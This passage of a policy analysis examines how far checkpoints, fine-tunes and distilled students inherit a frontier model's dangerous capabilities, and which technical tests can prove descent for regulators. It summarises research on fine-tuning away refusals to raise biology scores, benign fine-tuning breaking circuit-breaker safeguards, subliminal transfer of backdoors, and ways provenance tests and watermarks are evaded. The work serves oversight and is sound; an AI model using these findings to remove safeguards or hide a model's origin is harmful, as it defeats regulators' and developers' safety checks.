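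For M's family, restriction is the better default. On 1 August the developer could immediately give C and S the same level as M, then lower it for S if tests showed a clear gap between it and M. Waiting for separate results would leave both at their old level for weeks. P would need its own tests even if C had passed every test in February, because the partner's own data might have given P an ability that C lacked.

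## Experiments on whether descendants keep dangerous capabilities

Giving C and S the same level as M until tests show otherwise makes sense only if they probably share M's dangerous capability. Experiments on real models give a rough idea of this probability, which differs between checkpoints, fine-tunes and students. Few of them measure dangerous skills directly, and most use programming, mathematics or general knowledge as a stand-in.

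### How late in training abilities arrive

C branched off from M's training run five-sixths of the way through, so comparing the two requires knowing what M learned in the last sixth. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, tested nine checkpoints from the pretraining of a model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. Because the checkpoints were base models, the researchers gave each one the first three steps of another model's attempt and let it continue.

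| Checkpoint | Bugs fixed at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| End of stage 2 | 10.15% |
| Two-thirds of the way through stage 3 | 22.95% |
| End of stage 3 | 27.30% |
| End of stage 4 | 29.95% |
| End of stage 5 | 30.65% |

The model gained more than half of its final score in stage 3, when the developers first added step-by-step records of agents at work. They also quadrupled the length of the training texts in that stage, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

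Standard benchmarks missed much of the change. In the last third of stage 3, the bug-fixing score rose by 4.35 points, while the combined score on tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code rose by 0.09. A developer who compared C with M only on general tests could conclude that they were almost equal and miss a difference in one skill. General scores can also rise late in training. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an 11-point gain during midtraining, to 65.68%, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

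For C, the content of the last 10 trillion tokens therefore matters more than their share of the compute. If they were ordinary web text, C probably has most of M's capabilities. If the developer saved its specialist biology data for the end, C may lack the capability that the August tests found. But if M gained that capability in one short stage of training, a partner with the right data could perhaps add it to C in another short stage.

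An earlier checkpoint is occasionally stronger than a later one. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes a model with 70 million parameters that partly lost its ability to continue repeated patterns. A score for the underlying mechanism fell from 0.93 to 0.36 late in training. The model was tiny and the ability simple, so this is only weak evidence that C could outperform M at anything important.

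A low score for C would also be hard to interpret. Qin and colleagues ran the same base model weights on the same 100 bugs in different formats. The model fixed 4.33% when it had to write everything in JSON, a rigid data format, but 33% in a looser mixture of formats. *EvoLM* found that checkpoints saved before the decay phase have a further handicap, and a partner can remove it with little compute.

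### What further training adds

P starts with most of what C can do, and the partner's training may add to it.

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had skilled engineers, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not train such a model from scratch. P's fine-tuning would fit within that budget, at about $2.8 million at the prices used earlier. The researchers used reinforcement learning to remove the model's refusals and make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

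Scores in biology rose substantially. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline of about 20%. Most of the improvement in biology came from web browsing and from ending refusals. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though some of its training data targeted that skill.

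The training had little effect on cybersecurity performance. Scores on professional-level hacking challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and every version failed all the simulated network attacks unless it received hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach too early.

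The fine-tuned versions performed worse than OpenAI's o3 overall but about as well as o3 in external biology tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached the High level in either field.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning a finished model mostly brings out abilities it already has. It can't establish an upper limit on the gain from fine-tuning, because a better attack might do more. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and additional pretraining might have helped. Their result also depends on the parent model, because the same modest gain could push a model that started just below a capability threshold over it.

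The result is less reassuring about P, because gpt-oss had already had extensive reinforcement learning and C had none. Qin and colleagues compared two other base models with their finished versions on the bug-fixing test. One base model scored 34% and its finished version 49%, while the other scored 38% and its finished version 74%. The test procedures for base and finished models differed, so these are only rough measures of what post-training adds. Still, they suggest that a partner that gives C its first full post-training could improve it far more than OpenAI improved gpt-oss.

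### What the parent never learned

Knowledge may be harder to add through fine-tuning if the parent model never had it. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For some, they first filtered the training data to remove biology text that could help someone make a weapon. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of documents.

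The unfiltered model scored 43% on multiple-choice questions about such biology, and the strictly filtered one scored 35%; guessing would give 25%. On a harder version, which did not show the options side by side, they scored 36% and 24% respectively. The two models' average scores on general tests differed by about half a point.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the missing material, in about 10,000 steps, and the models still resisted learning it. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, which further trains a finished model to scramble its processing of dangerous material. That safeguard quickly failed, even when the researchers fine-tuned on harmless Wikipedia text. The partner could therefore accidentally disable such a safeguard while training C for customer service.

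P could contain knowledge that C lacked on 1 March. The partner used 1.1 trillion tokens, about 3,600 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues. That is 2.2% of the parent's pretraining tokens, compared with less than 0.06% in their experiment. The filtered models could also answer the questions well when the prompt contained the relevant passage, so a fine-tune with a search tool may not need to have the material in its weights.

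Training on somewhat less biology also doesn't show that a checkpoint lacks the dangerous capability. OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half when it pretrained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, whose training data had no such cut, and found similar performance in biology after removing both models' refusals. If C was trained on five-sixths of the biology that M was trained on, it could easily be just as capable.

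### How much of a teacher's ability a student keeps

The best-known early evidence comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a Chinese reasoning model. Its developers used R1 to produce 800,000 training samples and fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models on them, without reinforcement learning. The smallest of these student models, with 1.5 billion parameters, beat non-reasoning models on mathematics tests. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that the students also did better than small models that DeepSeek had tried to train directly with reinforcement learning.

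Newer results vary widely from skill to skill. For *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on the outputs of three commercial models. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and on MATH, which has harder competition problems:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
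| Outputs of Gemini 3 Flash | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Outputs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Outputs of GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

Training on a teacher's worked solutions raised the score on the easier test about 50 points more than training on questions and answers alone, but only 1 to 5 points more on the harder test. The starting score of 0.8% is so low that the untrained model probably often failed to give its answer in the expected form. Some of the 50 points may therefore reflect better formatting rather than better arithmetic.

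A fairer measure is the share of the gap between student and teacher that the training closes:

share closed = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) applies this measure to a student with fewer than a billion parameters that learned to summarise text. The student closed 92% of the gap in summary length but only 12% of the gap in faithfulness to the source. It scored higher than its teacher on one classification task, but only because the reference labels were skewed. Length is presumably much easier to imitate than accuracy. If dangerous skills transfer the same way, a student could write confident weapons advice in its teacher's style but get the details wrong.

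Distillation may also make a student more reliable without teaching it much that is new. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) reports mathematics experiments with an 8-billion-parameter teacher and several smaller students. Every student's average first-try score rose, but no student's new first-try score on any benchmark exceeded what that student had achieved before distillation when allowed repeated tries. A tester would therefore have to give a comparable model many attempts to tell whether S gained an ability from M or only became more reliable. The difference matters less to someone who needs a working answer on the first try.

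A stronger teacher usually, but not always, produces a better student. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that when two teachers differed greatly in performance, the stronger one produced students that were better or about as good. By contrast, *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that improving the teacher eventually makes the student worse, because the student can no longer imitate it well. These results therefore don't settle whether a much larger M would have made S more dangerous.

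None of these experiments measures how M's outputs affected S's capabilities. The developer trained S from scratch, mostly on other data, while most of the students above were existing models given a short round of extra training. The right comparison would be an otherwise identical model trained without M's trillion tokens. Training it would cost about $1 million, which a company that spent $150 million on M can afford.

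### A capability that stays behind

Distillation can also produce a student model that lacks an ability its teacher still has. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) studied unlearning, which means training a model to stop showing a particular ability. The usual methods only suppress the ability, and a little fine-tuning restores it.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean and then made it unlearn Korean. They used this model as a teacher, training a student with random starting weights to match its outputs, and then fine-tuned both on Korean for up to 500 steps. The teacher quickly recovered its Korean, but the student learned much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the language.

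In another experiment, Lee and colleagues tested the effect of starting weights by training two students to match a model that had learned only English. One student began with random weights and the other with the weights of the bilingual model. Both ended up behaving almost exactly like their teacher, so a test of behaviour alone would not have told them apart, but the second relearned Korean far faster.

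The researchers also tried starting points in between, by mixing the altered model's weights with random noise:

starting weights = (1 − α) × teacher's weights + α × β × noise

Here α sets how much of the teacher to discard, and β sets the strength of the noise. A higher α made the old ability harder to recover, but repairing the model's other abilities then took more compute. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80% of the compute. For Korean, an α of 0.2 was enough to help noticeably, but for multiplication and division α had to be at least 0.55.

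The method also made a model with 2 billion parameters more resistant to relearning hazardous biology and cybersecurity, but its MMLU score fell by about 5 points. Lee and colleagues think the drop happened because they distilled on too little data. The student was also less robust when the first step had left some of the unwanted ability in the teacher.

These findings apply to a student only if its developer makes the teacher unlearn the capability before distillation. They don't apply to S, which M's developer released in June, before it knew there was anything to remove. The developer could now make M unlearn the capability and distil a replacement for S, at little extra cost if it was going to distil a new model anyway. It would also need to check the other 14 trillion tokens, since the replacement could learn the same knowledge from them.

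### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A result from 2025 seems to point in the opposite direction. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can acquire a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The researchers instruct a teacher to love cats and have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest. The student then names cats more often when asked for its favourite animal.

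Cloud and colleagues found the effect when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when the two models had independent starting weights. Their explanation is that if two networks start from the same weights, training the student to match the teacher's outputs also moves its weights towards the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about.

Later researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depended on the size of the adapter used for training and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. In one case, a student named wolves in 50% of answers when tested with the opening instruction used in its training, but in only 13% without it. The untrained model named them in 9%. However, Tang, Anand and Paulo produced the effect while training all the weights of a small model (*Tracing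 Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026).

They also tested which shared features matter. In the table, a run counts as a success if the student chose the animal more often than every comparison student whose teacher had no such preference:

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
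| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

A common starting point is therefore not necessary, but it makes the effect much stronger in these models. However, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that preferences for cats, dogs or tigers did not transfer in either direction between two larger models from different families. Both findings could be right, because Tang and colleagues mostly used very small base models and often saw the strongest transfer between different models only after training long enough to damage the student's language.

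Experiments with number sequences may also understate what ordinary text can transmit. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that transfer between different models is possible when the teacher answers a broad range of questions. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's next-token probabilities, teacher-student pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage over pairs from different models.

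In M's family, C would be the model most likely to inherit M's traits this way if the partner bought M's outputs and trained C on them, because C and M share both their starting weights and 50 trillion tokens of training. S and O have their own weights, so the effect would probably be weaker in them, though S's developer could strengthen it by supplying M's probabilities.

It is much less clear that a dangerous capability could be transferred this way. Most of the experiments concern a preference for some animal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that researchers have also transferred backdoors (hidden triggers for some behaviour) and the ability to predict the outputs of a small random network. Predicting those outputs is a capability, but a far simpler one than virology. A preference can be a single direction in a model's internal activity, whereas designing a pathogen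 takes a large body of knowledge. Filtering the biology out of M's outputs would probably keep most of that knowledge from S, but S might still pick up a harmful tendency.

### Whether a size or compute ratio could work

The share of a teacher's ability that a student keeps depends on the skill, even when the two models stay the same, so a simple rule based on relative size could presume a dangerous student safe. S has 2.7% of M's parameters, so a rule that presumed students safe below 5% would clear it. Suppose that a dangerous capability begins at a score of 50 on some test, that M scores 90, and that S would have scored 20 without M's outputs. If S closed 12% of the gap, as the small summariser did for faithfulness, it would score 28. If it closed 92%, as the summariser did for length, it would score 84, above the threshold.

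The rule also doesn't account for how far the teacher is above the line. If M scored 55 and S closed 80% of the gap, S would score 48, below the line. If M scored 90, S would score 55, above the line, by closing only half the gap. A size ratio that was safe for one teacher could therefore be unsafe for a stronger one. *Distillation Scaling Laws* predicts a student's average error from the size of each model, the number of tokens used to train the teacher and the number used for distillation. A size ratio leaves out both token counts, and average error is a poor guide to a single dangerous skill.

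Compute ratios work no better for fine-tunes. O'Brien and colleagues note that attackers can undo most existing safeguards within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. At their own batch size, 300 steps use about 10 million tokens, or 0.002% of their models' pretraining. A limit low enough to cover such an attack would also cover nearly every fine-tune. For checkpoints, a ratio would have to account for the order of the training data, because a single stage can contribute more than half of the final score.

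To test a size ratio properly, researchers would need to train students of several sizes from the same teacher, train an otherwise identical model for each student without the teacher's outputs, and score all of them on hazardous skills. They would also need to repeat the experiment with other teachers and after further fine-tuning of the students. None of the experiments above does this, so they give no basis for presuming that S is safe because it is small.

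## Technical tests of whether one model descends from another

Before a regulator can treat P as a descendant of C, or O as a student of M, someone has to show that it is one. M's developer knows how it made S, but the partner and the outsider could deny any connection between their models and M. How strong the proof can be depends mainly on whether the tester has the developers' records, the weights of both models, or only the answers that the suspect model gives to customers.

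### Developer records

The most direct proof of descent is a record made when the model is shared. When M's developer gives C to a partner on 1 March, it can record the training step and token count, compute a hash of the file and add the partner to a register of recipients. If an identical file later appears on a download site, the hash identifies it as C with a negligible chance of error. But if several partners received identical files, the register only narrows down who leaked it.

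Training logs can also prove things that no test of a finished model can. The partner's log would show that P started from C and that training it from there used 2 × 10^24 FLOP. P's weights might reveal that it started from C, but not how much compute the training used, which the European one-third rule depends on.

Companies write their own records and can get them wrong. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found strong statistical evidence that Pythia 2.8B Deduped, a model researchers often use to study training, was documented incorrectly. Despite its name, it had apparently learned from the version of its dataset that still contained duplicates. Nobody had an obvious reason to falsify that record, but a company might if it faced a large fine.

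### Comparing weights

If both models' weights are available, a tester can check whether they come from the same training run. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) do this by trying to rule out the null hypothesis that the two models started from separately drawn random weights.

The test relies on the fact that the order of hidden units in a model file is arbitrary. Each layer contains thousands of these units, and swapping two of them, along with the weights connected to them, leaves the model's output exactly the same. Fine-tuning doesn't reorder the units, so a parent and its fine-tune normally have matching units in the same positions, which would not be expected of two unrelated models.

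A layer with five hidden units can be arranged in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. If the models were unrelated, each order would be equally likely to give the best match, so the original order would come out best once in 120 times, or 0.8%. This is the p-value, the probability of a match at least this good if the null hypothesis is true. Some real models have more than 14,000 units in a layer, so the p-value for a true relative can be extremely small.

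The simplest version of the test has four steps:

1. Measure the distance between the weights of the two models.
2. Make 99 copies of the first model, each with its units in a random order.
3. Measure the distance from each copy to the second model.
4. Compute p = (1 + the number of copies at least as close as the original) / 100.

With 99 copies, p cannot fall below 0.01, however closely the models are related. Zhu and colleagues therefore also use a faster version. It pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, checks whether the pairs follow the original order, and combines the results from all layers.

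Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on 21 models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama 7B. The tests identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. One of the models, Llemma, had received further training on 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as its parent was originally trained on. P's further training used only about 2.2% as many tokens as C's original training, so a weight test should easily link P to C. Zhu and colleagues also trained two models on the same data with different starting weights and data order, and found no sign of a false match.

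The comparison with reordered copies is essential because raw similarity can be misleading. By one measure of output difference, Llama 2 was further from its own fine-tune, CodeLlama, than from two independently trained models. Earlier researchers found similar problems with raw distances between weights.

A company trying to hide a model's origin could defeat the basic tests by rearranging the file. Zhu and colleagues have a more robust version that first matches up the units of the two models and also works across different architectures. It has no mathematical guarantee about false alarms, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs looked as they should for a valid test. It still found the link after the researchers retrained single layers of a model from scratch. It also identified which layers Meta kept from Llama 3.1 8B when cutting it down to make two smaller models.

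That last result is useful for European law, where S's compute count depends on whether S started from a slimmed-down copy of M's weights or from random ones. A regulator with the weights of both models could probably tell which.

Weight tests have three limits for M's family. They don't show the direction of descent, so a match between P and M is equally consistent with P coming from M, M from P, or both from C. They also classify a student with its own starting weights as independent, even if it learned entirely from its teacher's outputs. Finally, the tester needs the weights of both models. The European Commission can demand access to a provider's model, but the partner is probably not P's provider.

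### Comparing internal representations

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, compare what happens inside two models while they process the same text. The tester runs 200 short texts through both and records the activations (the numbers passing through the model) in a chosen layer. For each model, the tester then works out which texts produce similar activations and which produce different ones. If two models group the texts in the same way, they are probably related. With X and Y as the two sets of activations, the score is:

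similarity = HSIC(X, Y) / √(HSIC(X, X) × HSIC(Y, Y))

HSIC measures how strongly the two patterns of similarity vary together, and the division keeps the score between 0 and 1. Reordering or rescaling the activations doesn't change the score, and the two models can be different sizes.

Zhang and colleagues used Llama 2 7B as the parent. Its fine-tuned and compressed versions scored 0.96 on average, while unrelated models scored 0.24. Llemma still scored 0.996, and the method worked on versions that had lost up to 90% of their parameters. A model made by combining the weights of three parents scored between 0.94 and 0.96 with each.

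The evidence is less clear for merges in which one model learns from the output probabilities of several others, a method that closely resembles distillation. One such model scored 0.67 and 0.62 with two of its source models, but these scores are hard to interpret because REEF doesn't provide a p-value. For a second merge of this kind, Zhang and colleagues report much higher scores of 0.9278, 0.9701 and 0.9991. These match the scores they report for three pruned Llama models to four decimal places, so one set is probably a copying error.

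REEF is also better at identifying a model's family than its parent. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reran it on 22 suspect models, with close relatives of the true parents among the candidates. REEF ranked the true parent first in 15 cases and in the top three in 21. In M's family, it might well show that P is related to M without showing whether P came from M or C.

### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

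The problem of judging a similarity score without a baseline became public in July 2025. Huawei had released its Pangu Pro MoE model as open source on 30 June, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. On 4 July, an entity calling itself HonestAGI claimed in a published analysis that the model had an "extraordinary correlation" with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B, as reported in Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025).

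The main evidence that Huawei's Pangu derived from Alibaba's Qwen was a correlation of 0.927 between the distributions of the two models' attention parameters, the weights that determine which earlier words a model draws on. TMTPost (2025) adds that Huawei's published code contained the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". An anonymous person who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica wrote the analysis. ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025) reports that a former employee also claimed Pangu had reused elements of Qwen.

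Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that it had developed Pangu in-house and had not built it by further training another company's model. It said it had trained Pangu on Huawei's own Ascend chips and had followed the relevant standards when using other open-source code.

That reply is a reasonable explanation for the copyright notice, since a company can reuse code for running a model without reusing the model's weights. The correlation is harder to dismiss, but it is also hard to interpret because a distribution summarises many weights at once, and two models could have similar distributions without sharing a single weight. To judge whether 0.927 was unusual, readers would need to know how often unrelated models score that high. Zhu and colleagues' results are a good reason not to trust a raw similarity score without such a baseline.

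The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder found an archived copy. The July reports contain an accusation and a denial but no independent finding for either side. The more robust weight test would have suited this dispute, since anyone could download both models and the test works on models that differ in size and architecture.

### Comparing answers

Often a tester can only send prompts to the suspect model and read its replies. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed a test for this situation. The tester sends the same random prompts to the suspect, the possible parent and several control models known not to be the parent, and records only the next token each model produces. A derived model's tokens should match its parent's more often than those of any control.

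Suppose a tester suspects that P comes from C and uses 100 prompts and three controls. P and C choose the same token on 60 prompts. Since all competent models sometimes agree, the question is whether 60 is clearly more than P's agreement with each control. For a control that agrees with P on 45 prompts, the average of the two rates is 0.525, and the standard calculation is:

z = (0.60 − 0.45) / √(2 × 0.525 × 0.475 / 100) ≈ 2.12

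This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.017. The tester makes three such comparisons, and each is another chance for a fluke. The test therefore sorts the p-values and holds the smallest to the strictest limit:

| Control model | Prompts on which it agrees with P | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 0.0002 | 0.017 |
| B | 40 | 0.002 | 0.025 |
| D | 45 | 0.017 | 0.05 |

All three p-values are below their limits, so the tester concludes that P derives from C. If control D had agreed with P on 50 prompts, its p-value would have been 0.08 and the tester would have found no link. With 1,000 prompts and the same agreement rates of 60% and 50%, the link would have been clear.

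Using more prompts also raises the risk of false positives. With 10,000 prompts, agreement of 52% against 50% would be statistically significant, but so small a difference could easily come from similar training data. Nikolić and colleagues found that adding prompts increased both the number of true relations detected and the number of false positives.

One test of model descent, evaluated on more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters, identified 80 to 90% of the derived models using 3,000 prompts, and 90 to 95% of its positive results were correct. When a single suspected parent was named in advance, nearly all positive results were correct. But with only four randomly chosen control models, the share of correct positive results fell to 55% on one set of models and below 10% on another. A regulator would need control models that resemble the suspected parent, such as other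 medical models if the parent is a medical model.

The 5 to 10% error rate would be a serious problem in an enforcement case. Nikolić and colleagues note that a mistaken finding could lead to legal action or force a company to retrain a model. Their test also assumes that the developer is not trying to hide the suspect model's origin. *Stemma* (2026), a newer test that also needs only text from the suspect model, makes the same assumption.

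### Traces of the order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues propose a test that also works through queries, but it relies on the order in which the parent saw its training data rather than on whether the two models give similar answers. They point out that independently trained models with similar training data can behave more alike than a parent and its real descendant.

A model tends to retain recent training examples slightly better than older ones. Developers normally shuffle their data, so the order is random and unique to one run. The tester takes a sample of the parent's training texts and measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each one. If the texts that came later in the parent's run are consistently more probable, the suspect must have some connection with that run. An unrelated model trained on the same texts would show no such pattern, because it was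 trained on them in a different order.

The pattern is faint, with correlations usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample makes it clear. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tunes of the open Pythia and OLMo models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The p-value was at most 10^-8 in all but six cases. The pattern was detectable in models made by averaging several fine-tunes, and in one model after 2.3 trillion tokens of further pretraining. Three of the test's clearest failures were on small models that further training had badly damaged.

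This test might be able to separate C from M, which the weight tests cannot do. C never saw the last 10 trillion tokens of M's run. If P's memory of those tokens correlated with their order in the run, P would have to come from M. If the correlation appeared only for earlier tokens, C would more likely be the parent. Kuditipudi and colleagues did not try this, and the signal is so faint that the test might need a very large sample.

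Only M's developer has the ordered training data and may not want to publish it. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing a harmless part, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles, so that an outsider can check the result. A regulator could require developers to deposit a record of this order before a dispute arises.

They also tried to identify a model from text alone, without prompting it. The more sensitive method requires retraining copies of the parent on the last part of its training data in a new order. For M, repeating just the last 1% of the run would cost about $1.5 million per copy at the prices used earlier. In small experiments, the method stopped working once fine-tuning used 1% as much data as the original run, and the partner used more than twice that much.

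### Watermarks that pass to a student

None of the tests above reliably identifies a student like O, which was not built from M's weights. To trace such a student, M's developer has to mark M's outputs before the student is trained on them.

A text watermark exploits the many points at which several next words would do equally well. In the basic method described by Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, a secret key and the last few tokens produce a number R between 0 and 1 for each possible next token. The numbers look random to anyone without the key. If the model gives a token the probability p, it chooses the token with the highest value of:

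R^(1/p)

Across many keys, each token comes up on average as often as it would without the watermark. Someone with the key can recompute R for every token in a text and add up the values of −ln(1 − R). In unmarked text, each token adds 1 on average, so 10,000 tokens should score about 10,000, with a standard deviation of 100. A score of 10,500 would be very strong evidence of the watermark.

In 2024, Tom Sander and others reported that a model trained on watermarked text picks up traces of the watermark, an effect they called radioactivity. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains how their test works when the suspect model's weights are available. The tester feeds watermarked text to the model and counts how many of its predicted next tokens are on a "green list" that the watermark key favours. A model that was not exposed to the watermark in training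 should score no better than chance. The tester must exclude cases where the model repeats a green-list token from the prompt, because these could produce a false positive.

*Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes the best current test for a student model that a tester can only query. The tester collects the suspect's answers and calculates how training on them would shift the weights of a separate small model. The tester then does the same with text that the teacher produces under the real watermark key and under 999 decoy keys, and removes the shifts that ordinary models have in common. If the real key matches the suspect better than every decoy does, the p-value is 1/1,000.

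Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 student models on a teacher model's mathematical reasoning. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, their test caught 79% of the students with the watermark type that was easiest to detect and 45% of those with the hardest. The older method for the same situation caught 29% and 1.3%. Most of the students that the new test missed had learned little mathematics from the teacher.

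The test still worked after reinforcement learning and mild compression. But after further fine-tuning on unmarked general reasoning, it caught only 1 to 2% of the students at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A test with access to the students' weights and the exact text used for distillation still caught at least 82%. M's developer might have that text if it kept logs of what it sold to the outsider, but it would also need O's weights.

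Several other conditions make the method difficult to use on M's family:

- **The share of marked text.** The test did no better than chance when at most 10% of the training examples carried the watermark. M supplied less than 7% of S's training tokens. O would be easier to catch if the outsider used M's answers for most of its post-training.
- **The subject.** Students of mathematics rarely gave a positive result when the researchers tested them on programming or chat. A regulator worried about biology would have to test O on biology, and a negative result would not clear it.
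- **The date.** A watermark cannot help with text that a model produced before its developer switched the watermark on. Claude models launched in the EU since 2 August 2026 mark their text from launch, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. If M's developer did the same only from August, the data for S and anything O's developer collected in spring would carry no mark.

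A positive result shows only that O learned from M's marked text, not how the outsider got that text. The outsider could have used false accounts, bought it lawfully or found it in a public collection of M's answers, and the American bill on model theft treats these routes very differently. The watermark doesn't identify the customer either. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that neither the mark nor the key contains information about users, and that the mark is sparser in factual text and code.

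A developer can also use a teacher model only to score a student model's answers, as DeepSeek allegedly did with Claude. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) describes a way to plant a mark in the student through these scores alone. The mark remained detectable after further training, though deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it.

### Which relations an enforcer could prove

Whether a result is good enough for enforcement depends partly on how many models the regulator tests. Suppose it screens 10,000 public models, ten of which descend from M. A test with a false-alarm rate of 1% would wrongly flag about 100 models and correctly flag at most ten. At 0.1%, it would wrongly flag about ten. At 10^-8, which the weight and data-order tests often reach, it would almost certainly wrongly flag none. A p-value of 0.01 doesn't mean that a model is 99% likely to descend from M. The same p-value is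 much stronger evidence if the regulator already had another reason to suspect that model.

| Relation | Best available proof | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of C | Matching hash | Fails once anyone changes the file |
| P, fine-tuned from C | Weight test, with the handover record | Needs P's weights |
| A merge that includes M | Weights or internal representations | Little evidence on false alarms |
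| S, the developer's own student | The developer's records | Outsiders can hardly check them |
| O, an outsider's student | Watermark in M's outputs | Must be in place beforehand, and further training can hide it |

An enforcer could reasonably rely on the first two. The weight test would connect P to M's run, and the record of 1 March would show that the partner had C before it made P. Comparing answers is useful for deciding which models to investigate, but too error-prone to support a penalty on its own. A weight test should work well on a merged model if large parts of one parent remain recognisable, and less well if several similar parents contributed equally.

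Distillation is hardest to prove because the student shares no weights with its teacher, and what it learned from the teacher may be impossible to separate from what it learned elsewhere. M's answers also spread across the web, so O could contain traces of them even if its developer never queried M. A rule requiring O's developer to prove that O had not learned from M would be nearly impossible to satisfy, and would be hardest on small companies that kept few records of their data.

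It would be fairer to divide the burden according to who has the evidence. M's developer should have to keep hashes, training logs and a register of recipients, and list its own student models, because it can do so easily and nobody else can. If a regulator finds a strong match between the weights of P and C, the partner should have to produce its training logs or accept that P is a descendant. The regulator should need some positive evidence, such as a watermark result or account records, before it can demand an explanation of O's training data.

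M's developer should not be the only judge of that evidence, especially if O competes with M. The watermark test is valid only if the developer fixed its key in advance, because anyone who tried many keys would eventually find one that matched. Developers could deposit their keys with an independent tester, who could also check suspected descendants without revealing the key.

The standard of proof should also depend on the consequences. A fine or a ban needs very strong evidence of descent, but an order to test O for the capability found in M could require much less, since a mistake would only make O's developer pay for an unnecessary test. Hacker and Holweg's presumption that students share their teachers' capabilities would need a standard of this kind, because it applies only once someone has established which model was the teacher. If the regulator can query O, it could also run the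 August tests on O, and would then need proof of descent only if the law attached a duty or penalty to descent itself.

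## Copies made before anyone knew the threshold had been crossed

When the test results on M arrived on 1 August, the partner had held C for five months, and customers had been using P and S since June. To determine the duties of these models' holders, a regulator has to know whether the models are related to M, from what date the duties apply, and what it can demand from people who obtained a copy before anyone knew of the danger.

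### Start dates in the EU

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model joins the systemic-risk class as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes it has once it crosses the compute threshold. As an earlier stage of M, C was therefore already in the class when the partner received it. The August tests revealed a new danger in M but did not change either model's class.

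A provider may argue that its model is an exception, but making the argument does not suspend its duties. When they start or stop depends on what the Commission decides:

| What happens | When the extra duties start or stop |
|---|---|
| The model crosses 10^25 FLOP and its provider fails to notify | Start at the crossing |
| The provider contests the classification and loses | Start at the crossing |
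| The provider contests it and wins | Stop when the Commission tells the provider |
| The Commission later reverses a decision in the provider's favour | Apparently start at the reversal |
| The Commission designates a model for its capabilities or impact | Start when the Commission tells the provider |

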